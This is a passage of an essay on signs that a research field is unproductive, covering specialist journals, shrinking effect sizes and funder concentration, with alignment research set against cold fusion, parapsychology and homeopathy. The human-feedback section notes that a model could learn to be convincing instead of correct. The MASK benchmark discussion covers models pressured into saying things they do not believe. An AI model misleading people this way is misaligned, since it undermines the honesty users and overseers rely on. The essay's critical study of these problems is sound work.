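### Human-feedback training

Human-feedback training is more widely used than any other alignment method. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, without anyone defining a backflip in code. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT,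 and all the leading developers have used it or something similar.

This agenda produced a result. Earlier language models had learned to continue text, so they might answer a question by adding more questions. Human-feedback training made them much better at following instructions, which is progress on getting AI systems to do what their users intend. People who had no interest in alignment adopted the method because it worked.

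People disagree about what else the success of human-feedback training shows. Many alignment researchers want methods that will still work when a system's answers are too difficult for people to check. Human-feedback training rewards answers that people approve of, including answers with subtle mistakes that raters miss, so a model could learn to be convincing instead of correct. A company will soon notice if customers dislike its chatbot, but it may not notice errors that neither its raters nor its customers can detect.

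Commercial uptake is therefore good evidence only about failures that users would notice. Homeopathic remedies, an extreme example, sell to millions of people outside the field, partly because a customer whose cold goes away can't tell that it would have gone away anyway. Human-feedback training is much better supported, since its benefits on ordinary tasks are easy to test. But companies would have adopted it for those benefits whether or not it helped with tasks that people can't check, so its popularity is almost no evidence of whether it does.

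Adoption also left visible problems unsolved. Kramár and colleagues explain that they needed monitors because current methods of training models to refuse harmful requests are not robust enough. Some alignment researchers complain instead that human-feedback training made AI products more profitable and so drew more money into building powerful systems. Even if they are right that the result did more harm than good, a field can be productive and still make the world more dangerous.

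### Agendas without users yet

Some alignment agendas, such as agent foundations, are mainly for systems that don't exist yet. Nobody can use their finished methods today, so a lack of users is almost no evidence that an agenda is unproductive. If 98 percent of productive agendas of this kind and 100 percent of unproductive ones have no users after five years, finding no users raises the odds that an agenda is unproductive by only 2 percent.

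This can become a permanent excuse. To prevent that, researchers could specify the kind of system they are waiting for, such as a model that writes programs too long for its developers to review. Once such systems are in use, a lack of users starts to count against the agenda. The agenda is harder to defend if researchers keep postponing the date when they expect users as models improve.

Before then, a funder can look for by-products, such as a theorem that mathematicians use or a test that developers run on current models. Researchers can also try their methods on present-day tasks that resemble the future problem. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind now proposes to judge its tools by how well they do on such tasks. The reviewer agrees with the change but objects that the team doesn't explain how anyone would notice if a task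 stopped resembling the problem it stands for. If no one noticed, other researchers might adopt the tools widely and get good scores with them while the original problem remained unsolved.

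## Dependence on dedicated venues

A field depends on dedicated venues if most of its output appears in journals, conferences or forums where its own members are the editors and referees. Its members can then keep publishing even if nobody outside the field believes their results. Referees often belong to the same field as the authors, and when nobody outside the field uses its results yet, those referees may be the only people outside a project who check the work.

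### Venue share, referee overlap and rejection

The *venue share* is the fraction of a field's output that appears in dedicated venues. *Referee overlap* is the fraction of that output's referees who belong to the field. The *rejection rate* is the fraction of the field's submissions to general venues that editors reject. A high venue share does not prove that friends refereed the work or that outsiders rejected it, though critics may treat it as proof of either.

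If a field publishes a fraction *v*ⱼ of its papers in venue *j*, and a fraction *r*ⱼ of the referees for those papers are members of the field, its overall referee overlap is

Σ*v*ⱼ*r*ⱼ.

Suppose a field publishes 60 percent of its papers in its own journal, where 90 percent of the referees are members of the field, and the rest in general journals, where 30 percent are. Its overlap, the share of its papers' referees who are members, is 66 percent. Another field publishes 20 percent of its papers in its own journal, where 90 percent of the referees are also members. But general journals send its other papers to specialists, so 80 percent of the referees there are members. Its overlap is 82 percent, although its venue share is a third of the first field's. Large machine learning conferences also match papers to referees by expertise, so an alignment paper accepted at one may have had only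 alignment researchers as referees.

Neither number reveals the rejection rate, because researchers who prefer a specialist audience may never submit to general journals at all.

Referee overlap is closest to what worries critics. Danchev and colleagues found that centralised communities make less reliable claims about drugs and genes, but this supports the worry only indirectly, because they measured who wrote the papers, not who refereed them.

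### What a field gains and loses

Dedicated venues let members of a struggling field publish, cite each other, list the papers in job applications and show funders a record of activity. A healthy young field gets the same benefits, along with referees who understand the work and a vocabulary that authors don't have to explain each time. Crystallographers have had their own journal, *Acta Crystallographica*, since 1948, and few outsiders could find a mistake in a crystal structure.

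A field that depends on dedicated venues may lose readers who have no stake in it. In 1926, the chemists Paneth and Peters reported in general scientific journals that hydrogen had turned into helium inside palladium, an early version of cold fusion. According to *The Britz "Cold Fusion" Journal Bibliography*, another chemist objected the same year that palladium absorbs helium from the air and is very hard to clean. The bibliography also records that in 1927 Paneth and Peters discovered that heated glass had let helium into their apparatus, and they retracted the claim. It probably helped that nobody's journal or career depended on the claim, though they might have retracted it anyway.

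### Parapsychology and the 1969 vote

Parapsychologists have had their own publications since the Society for Psychical Research began in 1882, and J. B. Rhine's group at Duke University started the *Journal of Parapsychology* in 1937. Their professional body, the Parapsychological Association, dates from 1957. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Parapsychological Association (PA)*, candidates for professional membership must have written a paper that the association's membership committee considers good enough for a scientific journal. No journal has to have accepted the paper, so a candidate can qualify without convincing an outside editor.

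The association also wanted outside recognition, and its fourth application to join the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) succeeded. Dean, the officer who led three of the applications, describes the successful one in *Die Parapsychological Association* (2015), a posthumous translation of his account. He sent each of the twelve members of an AAAS committee about four pounds of documents, including reprints of the best recent research and a list of some 50 master's and doctoral theses. A field's own institutions help it build up this kind of record.

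On 30 December 1969 the AAAS council voted to admit the association. Dean estimated from the occupied tables that 160 to 180 delegates voted in favour and 30 to 35 against. Before the vote, the AAAS president told the delegates that the committee considered the association's subject to be controversial or non-existent phenomena, but was satisfied that the association used scientific methods and admitted critics as members. The anthropologist Margaret Mead then argued that scientists had often studied things the establishment didn't believe in.

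So the AAAS approved the association's methods without endorsing its results. A null field could pass the same test if its members used control groups and blinding. Dean nevertheless expected admission to protect members' university jobs, attract new members and make grants easier to get.

Ten years later, the physicist John Wheeler asked the AAAS to reconsider, as The New York Review of Books reported, but he failed. Discover's *American Association for the Advancement of PseudoScience* complains that the association displays its AAAS affiliation prominently to look respectable.

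Someone could calculate parapsychology's venue share by comparing the contents of the field's own journals with a list of relevant papers published elsewhere. The Parapsychological Association's bulletin regularly lists such papers from non-specialised journals, as in *Mindfield 8.2* (2016), although the compilers may have missed some.

### Cold fusion after the journals lost interest

Better counts exist for cold fusion. Until 2012, Britz, a chemist at Aarhus University, catalogued papers about it in mainstream journals, including those by critics. He listed 250 for 1989 and 320 for 1990, but 100 for 1992, 34 for 2000 and 8 for 2004.

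Cold fusion's own periodicals and conferences kept going. In *Preliminary survey on cold fusion*, a sympathetic review, the nuclear engineers Freire and Andrade (2021) report that most of the field's thousands of publications appeared in them. One exception was *Fusion Technology*, which published cold fusion papers until its editor, George Miley, retired around 2000.

At cold fusion's ninth conference, in 2002, an official of the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the field needed a society with a good name, a proper journal and awards. According to *About Us*, the society's history, researchers founded the International Society for Condensed Matter Nuclear Science (ISCMNS) the next year and also launched the *Journal of Condensed Matter Nuclear Science* (JCMNS). *About the JCMNS* lists Miley on the editorial board. The editor-in-chief, Jean-Paul Biberian, also wrote papers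 on cold fusion and chaired the field's 2004 conference. The society publishes the journal, runs a workshop, helps organise the main conferences and awards medals. It had 270 members in 2023.

A venue share is still hard to calculate. ISCMNS's *Library* describes an online library of more than 4,700 items, and Britz's list has 1,432 for 1989 to 2012. These counts suggest a general-venue share of about 30 percent, but the library includes books and news stories, and Britz's list includes papers by critics. Two-fifths of the papers on his list also date from the first two years, so the recent share is probably much lower. Counting conference papers and journal papers separately could include some work twice, since ISCMNS published the proceedings of the 25th conference as a volume of the journal.

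As critics leave a field, positive results become weaker evidence. Freire and Andrade counted how many research groups reported success each year and took rising numbers for some experiments as a sign that the field isn't pathological. But they assumed that successes came from supporters and failures from non-supporters, and they report that few outsiders have published criticism or negative tests since an early dispute about heat measurements. If only supporters still run the experiments, the number of successes can grow whether or not the effect is real.

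### Whether outsiders caused the dependence

Freire and Andrade blame some of the field's isolation on the difficulty of getting published. If editors reject sound papers because of their subject, authors have to publish elsewhere, and a high venue share reflects the editors' prejudice. This can happen to productive fields. Karl Pearson and his allies founded *Biometrika* in 1901 after a Royal Society referee attacked one of his papers, and it became one of the leading journals in statistics.

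In cold fusion, the timing supports only part of this explanation. The field's own journal appeared soon after *Fusion Technology* stopped taking cold fusion papers, but its separate conferences began when mainstream journals were publishing the most about the subject. Those journals also never stopped publishing the field's work entirely. *Condensed matter nuclear science (cold fusion)* presented the field's case in a journal of nuclear energy (Biberian, 2007), and Freire and Andrade's review appeared in the electrochemistry journal that had published the original claim.

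Britz also tagged many papers in his catalogue by whether their results were positive, negative or neither. If editors had turned against believers, positive papers should have disappeared much faster than negative ones. If both disappeared together, it is more likely that most scientists had lost interest.

Records of rejected papers would be more direct evidence. The *CMNS / LENR / Cold Fusion Journal Rejection Database* is an online form where researchers can report a rejection and rate how much the topic was to blame, from "No doubt" to "Not at all". It collects no acceptances, so fifty rejections could come from 60 submissions or from 500. The rejected authors are also not neutral judges of the reason. A useful record would include every submission, the referees' comments and what happened to the paper afterwards.

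Following up on the papers that general journals accepted would also help. If later checks confirm 16 of 20 accepted papers from the suspect field, compared with 12 of 20 on other subjects in the same journals, the editors were probably holding the field to a higher standard. If checks confirm only 4 of the field's 20, the editors were, if anything, too lenient. The comparison is imperfect because a few excellent papers can raise a field's average even if editors treat its borderline papers fairly.

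Freire and Andrade concede that no cold fusion group has produced anything useful. Prejudice may have kept away researchers and money that would have helped. But the papers that appeared in general journals aren't strong evidence that editors were wrong to reject the rest.

### New venues for alignment

Alignment researchers have recently begun founding refereed venues. ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, drew about 120 people in 2024, and its organisers published nine of the papers in April 2025. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, founders Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) argue that academic journals and conferences are a poor fit for abstract and long-term alignment research. They report that some academics find alignment work sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers find academics slow and unwilling to face the hard problems. The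 founders think there is substantial truth in many of these criticisms.

For the first issue, the organisers randomly assigned each submitter two other papers to referee. Referee overlap was therefore complete, but the referees often lacked expertise in what they were judging, even though competent referees are the main advantage of a specialist venue. For the second issue, the organisers planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and accept unsolicited ones.

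ILIAD's successor is a permanent journal. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, say it will give priority to work that deserves stricter assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to get into a machine learning conference. They don't give acceptance rates to support this. A second post from the journal, *An alignment journal features and policies*, criticizes workshops for not providing formal publications that help authors' careers.

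The Alignment Journal named its first editors in 2026 and began inviting selected submissions, with plans to open submissions to everyone in October. Its editors are looking mainly for theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments, and will decline most benchmark papers without review. MacKinlay and Riedel had no initial plans to publish replications of experiments, but the journal now invites refutations of published results and other negative findings. A paper must also be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. This rule is sensible for a specialist journal, but a paper can meet it without mattering to anyone outside the field.

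Referee overlap also depends heavily on who counts as a member, as the journal's editors show. The biographies of Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet list Alignment Forum profiles, while those of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy do not. Two of these six senior editors are insiders if membership means having such a profile, but five are if it means working on alignment or AI safety, which excludes only Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist.

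A high venue share also means different things for different agendas. Riedel said in 2025 that the ILIAD proceedings would generally avoid subjects that already had good journals, such as almost all interpretability. Interpretability researchers can also submit to general machine learning conferences. An interpretability group that publishes only on the Alignment Forum or its company's website has therefore either chosen to avoid outside referees or failed to satisfy them. Agent foundations researchers have fewer places to publish, so the same share is much weaker evidence against them.

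### What anyone could calculate

For an agenda with a few dozen papers, an analyst could look up each venue by hand instead of using the databases' unreliable venue fields. Preprints are harder to handle, since their authors may never submit them anywhere. For example, an agenda might have produced eight papers at general conferences, four at its own workshops, ten preprints that appeared nowhere else and eight forum posts.

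| Work counted | In dedicated venues | Total | Venue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference and workshop papers | 4 | 12 | 33% |
| The same plus forum posts | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| The same plus preprints | 12 | 30 | 40% |

None of these figures is wrong, so an analyst should publish the four counts along with any percentage. Papers on company websites need a separate category because they may not have been refereed. The analyst should also wait a year or two before counting the newest preprints, since some will still be under review.

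Preprints also make rejected researchers less dependent on dedicated venues. A parapsychologist rejected by general journals in 1960 needed a specialist journal to reach readers, but an alignment researcher can post a rejected paper online the same day. The paper then doesn't depend on any journal, but it may still have no outside referee.

Outsiders usually can't calculate referee overlap because conferences keep referees' names secret. Journals publish their editors' names, and referees who sign their reviews for the new alignment venues will provide a little more information, though they may not be typical.

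Rejection is easier to study in AI alignment than it was in cold fusion, because the organisers of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, leave rejected submissions and their reviews online. Suppose an agenda submitted 40 papers and ICLR accepted 10, or 25 percent, when its overall rate was 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 14 to 40 percent, which includes the overall rate, so a funder couldn't conclude from the rates alone that referees treated the agenda differently. The funder would learn more by reading the reviews to see whether referees rejected papers for errors, such as a mistake in a proof, or for not improving a benchmark score, which may be irrelevant to what the authors were trying to do.

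## Effect sizes that shrink over time

If the first studies find a large effect and later studies find a smaller and smaller one, the effect may never have been real. This pattern, called a *decline effect*, can be a warning sign about a field. An analyst can look for it only where many studies have measured the same thing, which rules out a lot of alignment research.

### Estimating the slope

The decline effect is the slope of reported effect size on year of study. Analysts usually estimate it by *meta-regression*, in which each data point is a whole study. If study *i* appeared in year *t*ᵢ and reported an effect of *y*ᵢ, the model is

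*y*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁(*t*ᵢ − *T*) + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ,

where *T* is the average year, *u*ᵢ is the real difference between that study's effect and the trend, and *e*ᵢ is sampling error. For a positive effect, a negative β₁ is a decline. Each study gets a weight of 1/(τ² + *v*ᵢ), where τ² is the variance of *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ is the variance of *e*ᵢ, so large studies count for more. The effects need a common unit, such as the difference between the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation. In that unit, a slope of −0.02 would take an effect from 0.5 to 0.3 in ten years.

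A test for a linear trend can miss an effect that shrinks suddenly. *Aging and Economic Preferences* reviews research on whether older people are more willing to wait for rewards. The first study, from 1994, found that they were much more willing, with a correlation of −0.72 between age and impatience. The second, from 2002, found a correlation of +0.30, and the pooled estimate has stayed close to zero since. The review found no linear trend over the decades, although the first result differed from the others by more than chance would explain. It therefore helps to also plot the effects by year, or to recalculate the average each time a new study appears. *A meta-evaluation of the quality of reporting and execution in ecological meta-analyses* describes both methods.

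### The winner's curse

Suppose a treatment raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers test it with 20 people in each group, and journals publish only statistically significant benefits. The standard error is √(2/20), or 0.32, so an estimate has to exceed 1.96 × 0.32 = 0.62 to be significant. About 9 percent of studies reach that threshold, and their average estimate is 0.77. Every published study exaggerates the effect at least threefold. This is called the *winner's curse*, because the published studies are the ones in which chance raised the estimate most.

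If researchers later run larger studies, the published effect falls even though the treatment works as well as it ever did.

| People per group | Smallest significant effect | Chance of publication | Average published effect | Average published effect if the true effect is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | 9% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 29% | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 89% | 0.21 | 0.15 |

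The last two columns are surprisingly similar. If samples grew from 20 to 500 people per group over ten years, the slope would be about −0.06 a year whether the treatment worked slightly or not at all. The studies' success rates would be very different. At 500 people per group, 89 percent of studies would detect the slight effect if it were real, and only 2.5 percent would find a benefit if there were none. But nobody can calculate the success rate if the failed studies aren't published.

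If researchers studying a worthless treatment always used 20 people per group, they would go on reporting an average benefit of 0.74 forever.

### Other causes of a decline

Published effects can also shrink because null results take longer to publish. Suppose ten studies begin every year from 2010. Five find an effect of 0.4 and are published after one year, while the other five find no effect and are published after three. The average effect among each year's publications is 0.4 in 2011 and 2012 and 0.2 from 2013 onwards, although the mix of results stayed the same.

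| Cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Journals select large effects from small early studies | Compare studies of the same size from different years |
| Null results take longer to publish | Date each study by when it began |
| Researchers adopt better methods | Compare old and new studies with the same controls, such as blinding |
| Researchers begin to study something else | Compare only studies of the same species, patients or behaviour |

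If the decline disappears in one of these comparisons, the cause it tests is probably responsible, though several causes may contribute. Leaving out one laboratory at a time is also useful, in case a single group produced most of the early results.

### How common declines are

In *Relationships fade with time*, Jennions and Møller (2002) examined 44 meta-analyses from ecology and evolutionary biology and found a small but statistically significant average decline in effect size over time. The decline remained after they controlled for sample size, so growing samples could not fully explain it. They thought the most likely cause was a bias against publishing weak or null results.

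Twenty years later, Costello and Fox (2022) tested 466 ecological meta-analyses and concluded that declines were rare. About 5 percent had a significant trend over time, roughly what chance would produce, and not all of them were downward. Much more often, the average stabilized as studies accumulated, because estimates from a few studies tend to be extreme.

In *Decline effects are rare in ecology*, a comment on that study, Yang, Lagisz and Nakagawa compared the study's method to vote counting. Vote counting is a problem here because a single meta-analysis has little power to detect a gentle slope. If effect sizes in every literature truly fall by 0.006 a year and the standard error of each estimated slope is 0.01, only about 9 percent of meta-analyses will find a significant decline.

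*Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude* pools the slopes of effect size over time from 87 meta-analyses in ecology and evolution. The average slope was −0.006 (95 percent confidence interval −0.009 to −0.002). Effect sizes declined significantly in 13 of the meta-analyses (15 percent) and non-significantly in another 54. So declines seem to be common but usually too small to notice in any one literature. Some pooled effects stay stable as new studies come in, such as the one in *Sexual selection and speciation*.

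If most of the 87 literatures are productive, a funder who treated any downward slope as a warning would wrongly flag about three-quarters of them. Requiring the slope to be statistically significant would reduce this to about 15 percent. These false alarm rates are rough because nobody has sorted the 87 into productive and unproductive literatures.

According to *The intriguing evolution of effect sizes in biomedical research over time*, the median reported ratio for factors that raise a risk fell from about 2.50 in 1990–1995 to about 2.11 in 2010–2015. Effect sizes fell in nearly all areas of biomedicine, and they fell most in genetics, which is also one of the most successful fields in medicine. Early geneticists often tested a few suspected genes in small samples and reported large effects, many of which failed to replicate. Later geneticists searched the whole genome in very large samples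 and found thousands of tiny effects that do replicate.

### Fish in acidified water

The most dramatic recent decline is in research on how fish behave when carbon dioxide makes sea water more acidic. In 2009 and 2010, biologists reported that it left reef fish unable to recognise the smell of predators. Clements, Sundin and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis reveals an extreme “decline effect” in the impacts of ocean acidification*, combined 91 studies. They measured each effect as

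|ln(*E*/*C*)|,

where *E* is the average response of fish in acidified water and *C* is the average in normal water. The mean was above 5 in 2009 and 2010 and below 0.5 after 2015. An effect of 5 means that one group's response was about 150 times the other's, while 0.5 means that it was about 1.6 times.

Clements and colleagues then checked whether the effects had shrunk because biologists had moved on to hardier animals. The decline remained when they kept only warm-water species, only larvae or only behaviour related to smell. Small samples were a more likely cause, since 13 of the 15 studies with average effects above 1 had fewer than 30 fish per group. Clements and colleagues also removed the 41 studies by the lead investigators of the original papers and found no apparent decline in the rest, which ran from 2012 to 2019.

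Philip Munday, one of those investigators, called the extreme decline a statistical artefact. Munday (2022), in *Reanalysis shows there is not an extreme decline effect*, objected most strongly to the treatment of zeros, which were more common in the earliest experiments. The formula doesn't work if either average is zero, so Clements and colleagues had replaced zeros with 0.0001. Suppose fish in acidified water spend 50 percent of their time near a predator's smell and other fish spend none. The effect is then ln(50/0.0001), or 13.1. Replacing the zero with 1 percent instead would give an effect of only 3.9. With different corrections and a revised set of studies, Munday found a gentler decline, from just under 3 to a value still well above zero in 2018 and 2019.

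Clements and colleagues replied in *Extreme original data yield extreme decline effects* that even Munday's version showed one of the strongest declines in ecology, and that papers by particular authors were mainly responsible. They seem to be right about the decline, which appears in both analyses. It is harder to say whether any effect remains. Esbaugh (2023) argues from physiological evidence in *Recalibrating the significance of the decline effect in fish ocean acidification research* that a declining effect shouldn't be equated with a negligible effect. Munday's final value doesn't show whether an effect remains, because averaging magnitudes counts errors in both directions as positive. If the true effect were zero and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, the average magnitude would still be 0.4.

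Whoever is right about the remaining effect, the decline happened because other biologists repeated the work and published smaller effects. The field corrected itself, although it took ten years.

### Null fields that hold steady

Effect sizes may not shrink in a null field, where every effect studied is truly zero. Sigurdson, Sainani and Ioannidis (2023, *Homeopathy can offer empirical insights on treatment effects in a null field*) analysed 50 randomised, placebo-controlled trials from highly cited meta-analyses of homeopathy. The average benefit was 0.36 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.51), and 40 of the 50 trials favoured homeopathy. Since the remedies typically contain no active ingredient, they treat this average as a measurement of bias.

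The trials date from 1978 to 2012, long enough for a decline to appear. Sigurdson and colleagues tested 77 variables for a correlation with effect size, and they don't list publication year among those that were even nominally significant. With 50 trials, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 wouldn't have been significant, so they could have missed a gentle decline. But nothing in the data resembles the fall in the fish studies. A funder who relied on this sign would have been concerned about fish biology but not about homeopathy.

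Parapsychology's longest series comes from *ganzfeld* experiments. A volunteer relaxes with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and white noise in the ears while a person in another room concentrates on a picture or film clip. The volunteer tries to pick it out from four candidates, so guessing should succeed 25 percent of the time. In a 1985 review of 28 studies, the parapsychologist Charles Honorton found success rates that correspond to about 35 percent. The next year, he and Ray Hyman, a sceptical psychologist, agreed on stricter standards. In 1994, Daryl Bem and Honorton reported 32 percent in automated experiments.

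The effect then seemed to vanish. In 1999 Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman combined 30 newer studies and found an average close to zero. But a 2010 review by Lance Storm and colleagues found a success rate of 32 percent again in the next 29 studies. When Patrizio Tressoldi and Storm analysed the whole series from 1974 to 2020, they found a small positive effect and no sign of a decline. The effect appeared to fall and then recover partly because the studies are small. A study needs about 250 sessions for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 32 percent from 25 percent, and most had far fewer.

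Parapsychologists take the lack of a decline as evidence that the effect is real. If the majority view is right and it isn't real, the series shows that bias can last more than forty years in a field that improves its methods and publishes some of its failures.

### Larger samples and tighter controls

A better test replaces the date in the regression with sample size and the quality of the controls. As samples grow and controls tighten, a real effect should settle at some value above zero, like the 0.2 in the example, while an effect produced by bias should keep shrinking as researchers remove the sources of bias.

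Homeopathy does badly on this test. The average benefit in Sigurdson and colleagues' trials falls from 0.36 to 0.29 when the more precise trials get more weight. A BMJ blog post reports that unregistered trials tended to find larger effects than publicly registered ones. The University of Marburg's *New publication about null effects* (2024) describes a reanalysis of the same 50 trials in which adjusting for the selective publication of significant results reduces the estimated effect to virtually zero.

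The effect in another of Bem's experiments disappeared under stricter controls. In 2011 he reported that students could guess which of two curtains would turn out to hide an erotic picture 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues repeated the experiment in ten laboratories. They agreed the design with both believers and sceptics and added safeguards against tampering with the data. In 2023 they reported a success rate of 49.89 percent in nearly 38,000 trials.

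The test can give false alarms, because tighter controls can remove the conditions that an effect depends on. A teaching method might work for the enthusiasts who invented it and fail in a large trial with reluctant teachers. That failure is still useful for a funder to know about, since the method probably won't work for most of the people expected to use it.

### Which alignment agendas have a series

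Either test requires an alignment agenda in which researchers repeat the same measurement against a fixed baseline. Adversarial robustness, the attempt to stop small changes to an input from fooling a model, probably comes closest. Since 2020 the public leaderboard RobustBench has tested defences for image classifiers against a standard set of attacks. Measured robustness also fell sharply under tighter controls in 2018, when Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner built stronger attacks against defences that ICLR had just accepted and at least partly beat seven of the nine.

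Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has more comparisons but a much messier series. An SAE rewrites a model's internal activity *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ*z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,

where each *d*ⱼ is a learned direction, or *feature*, *b* is a constant, and nearly all the *z*ⱼ are zero at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. Papers from 2023 reported features for things like DNA sequences and legal language in small models, and found them easier to interpret than single neurons. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main models.

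Single neurons are an easy baseline to beat, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. SAEs did much less well once researchers compared them with the methods people would otherwise use.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested how well different methods could steer a model to bring a concept, such as baseball, into its answers. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than even some very simple methods.

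Results on detecting concepts were similar. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares SAEs with ordinary probes under difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels. SAEs won on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed to have an advantage in combining information from many words, until the researchers gave the ordinary probes a way to do the same.

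*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a large gap between two methods in a test of controlling which language a model answers in. A direction calculated by subtracting the model's average activity in one condition from its average in another scored 84.5, while the same calculation with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features scored 42.3. But the two methods acted on different layers of the model, so Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against attributing the whole gap to the SAE.

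In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made a comparison similar to treating homeopathy as a null field. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with parts fixed at random values, or kept close to them, and scored them on the usual tests. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing what the model knows. So most of an SAE's score on these tests is no evidence that it has learned the right features. One objection is that the partly random SAEs still learned a good deal. In one version, the features could turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting directions, and the rest of the SAE trained normally.

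SAEs have also had some better results. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) labelled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept the 50 best matches in each subject. Steering with these features did almost as well as a common form of fine-tuning on AxBench's scoring, but worse than prompting. When they used randomly chosen features with the old labels, they got about the same poor scores as Wu and colleagues.

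### Why the series breaks

These studies look like a decline effect when put in order, but they don't establish one because each compared SAEs with a different baseline. SAEs outperformed neurons in 2023 and did worse than prompts and probes in 2025. By 2026, they only slightly outperformed partly random copies of themselves.

The method, the tasks and the models change too. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all of them, and they tested features with unusually good labels instead of typical ones. Their higher scores show how well SAEs can steer at their best. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), a new way of computing the features raised the accuracy of detecting a concept with a single feature from 0.667 to 0.808. That increase is much larger than the gap of 0.03 between trained and partly random SAEs, but it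 comes from a different model. The wording of a prompt can also greatly change the measured effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment in which the gain on the same sentiment task was 37 points with one prompt template and 3 points with another.

The different scoring scales are another obstacle. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2, language control scores from 0 to 100, and probing scores from 0 to 1, and there is no agreed way to convert between them.

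Researchers could still build a proper series retrospectively by choosing one open model and a fixed set of tasks and competing methods, then testing SAEs built by the methods of 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. Training one SAE took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so training five copies of each of the four versions would take about ten days, which a small research group could easily manage. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) already uses much of this design. It tests five copies of each SAE on four public datasets and compares them with both the model's full activity and randomly chosen features.

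Someone could also test whether the scores hold up with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, SAEs scored 0.719 for detecting concepts with one feature when trained on 5 million words or word fragments, and 0.735 when trained on a hundred times as much data. The effect doesn't shrink, but more data of the same kind seems unlikely to close a large gap with other methods.

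The evidence so far is fairly strong that SAEs are a poor choice for detecting or steering towards a concept that researchers can already name. It is less informative about finding concepts nobody thought to look for, which is where Lamsiyah and colleagues think SAEs are most useful. A probe can't do this, because someone has to choose the concept before training it. Interpretability researchers themselves produced much of the unfavourable evidence, and they would have been less likely to publish it if they were protecting their results.

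### Safety scores that rise with capability

Rising scores can also mislead. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined dozens of models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, then correlated that score with results on each safety benchmark. Many of the correlations were high, and many safety scores also rose with training compute. Developers could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

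Suppose the average score on an alignment benchmark rises from 50 to 70 in three years. If the usual relationship with capability predicts a score of 66 for the newer models, only 4 of the 20 points are left to explain, and those 4 are the ones to track over time. Subtracting the predicted gain can overcorrect, because a method that makes models both safer and more capable would lose credit for its success. Human-feedback training, which made models better at following instructions, is a plausible example.

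Testing the same fixed model with and without a method avoids the problem, since the model's capability can't change between the two tests. Better benchmarks can also help. MASK (Ren et al., 2025) first finds out what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them. An older kind of test that only counted true answers would have scored the larger models as more honest.

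### Agendas without an effect size

Purely theoretical agendas produce no effect sizes to put in the regression. Agent foundations, for example, produces definitions and theorems. The same goes for infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn when its models of the world are all incomplete, and for most work on *heuristic arguments*, an attempt to formalise good but unproven reasons to expect a neural network to behave in a certain way.

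Theorems have no effect sizes, so an analyst could instead record whether the proofs survive checking and whether later theorems need weaker assumptions. If a result at first holds only for an agent with unlimited computing power, and ten years later holds for one that could run on a real machine, the agenda has moved towards its goal. It probably hasn't moved closer if each new theorem needs new idealisations. This method requires an expert reader and doesn't produce a numerical trend, but several agendas have published enough theorems for someone to try it.

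## Reliance on a single funder

Reliance on a single funder, unlike shrinking effects, is a warning sign that applies to every kind of alignment research, because even purely theoretical work needs funding. If one funder provides most of a field's money, the work can continue without results for as long as that funder believes in it. But such a funder can also protect good work that others are too impatient to support.

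### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the largest funder's share of the money. Economists who study monopolies also use the Herfindahl index,

Σ*s*ᵢ²,

where *s*ᵢ is the share that funder *i* provides. The index is 1 if one funder pays for everything and 1/*n* if *n* funders pay equal amounts.

Suppose four funders give a field $6 million, $2 million, $1 million and $1 million a year. The largest share is 60 percent, and the index is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.42. The field is as concentrated as one with 1/0.42, or about 2.4, equal funders. If two funders gave $5 million each instead, the largest share would fall to 50 percent but the index would rise to 0.5. The largest share is the fraction of its money the field would lose if the main funder left, while the index also reflects how many other funders researchers could turn to.

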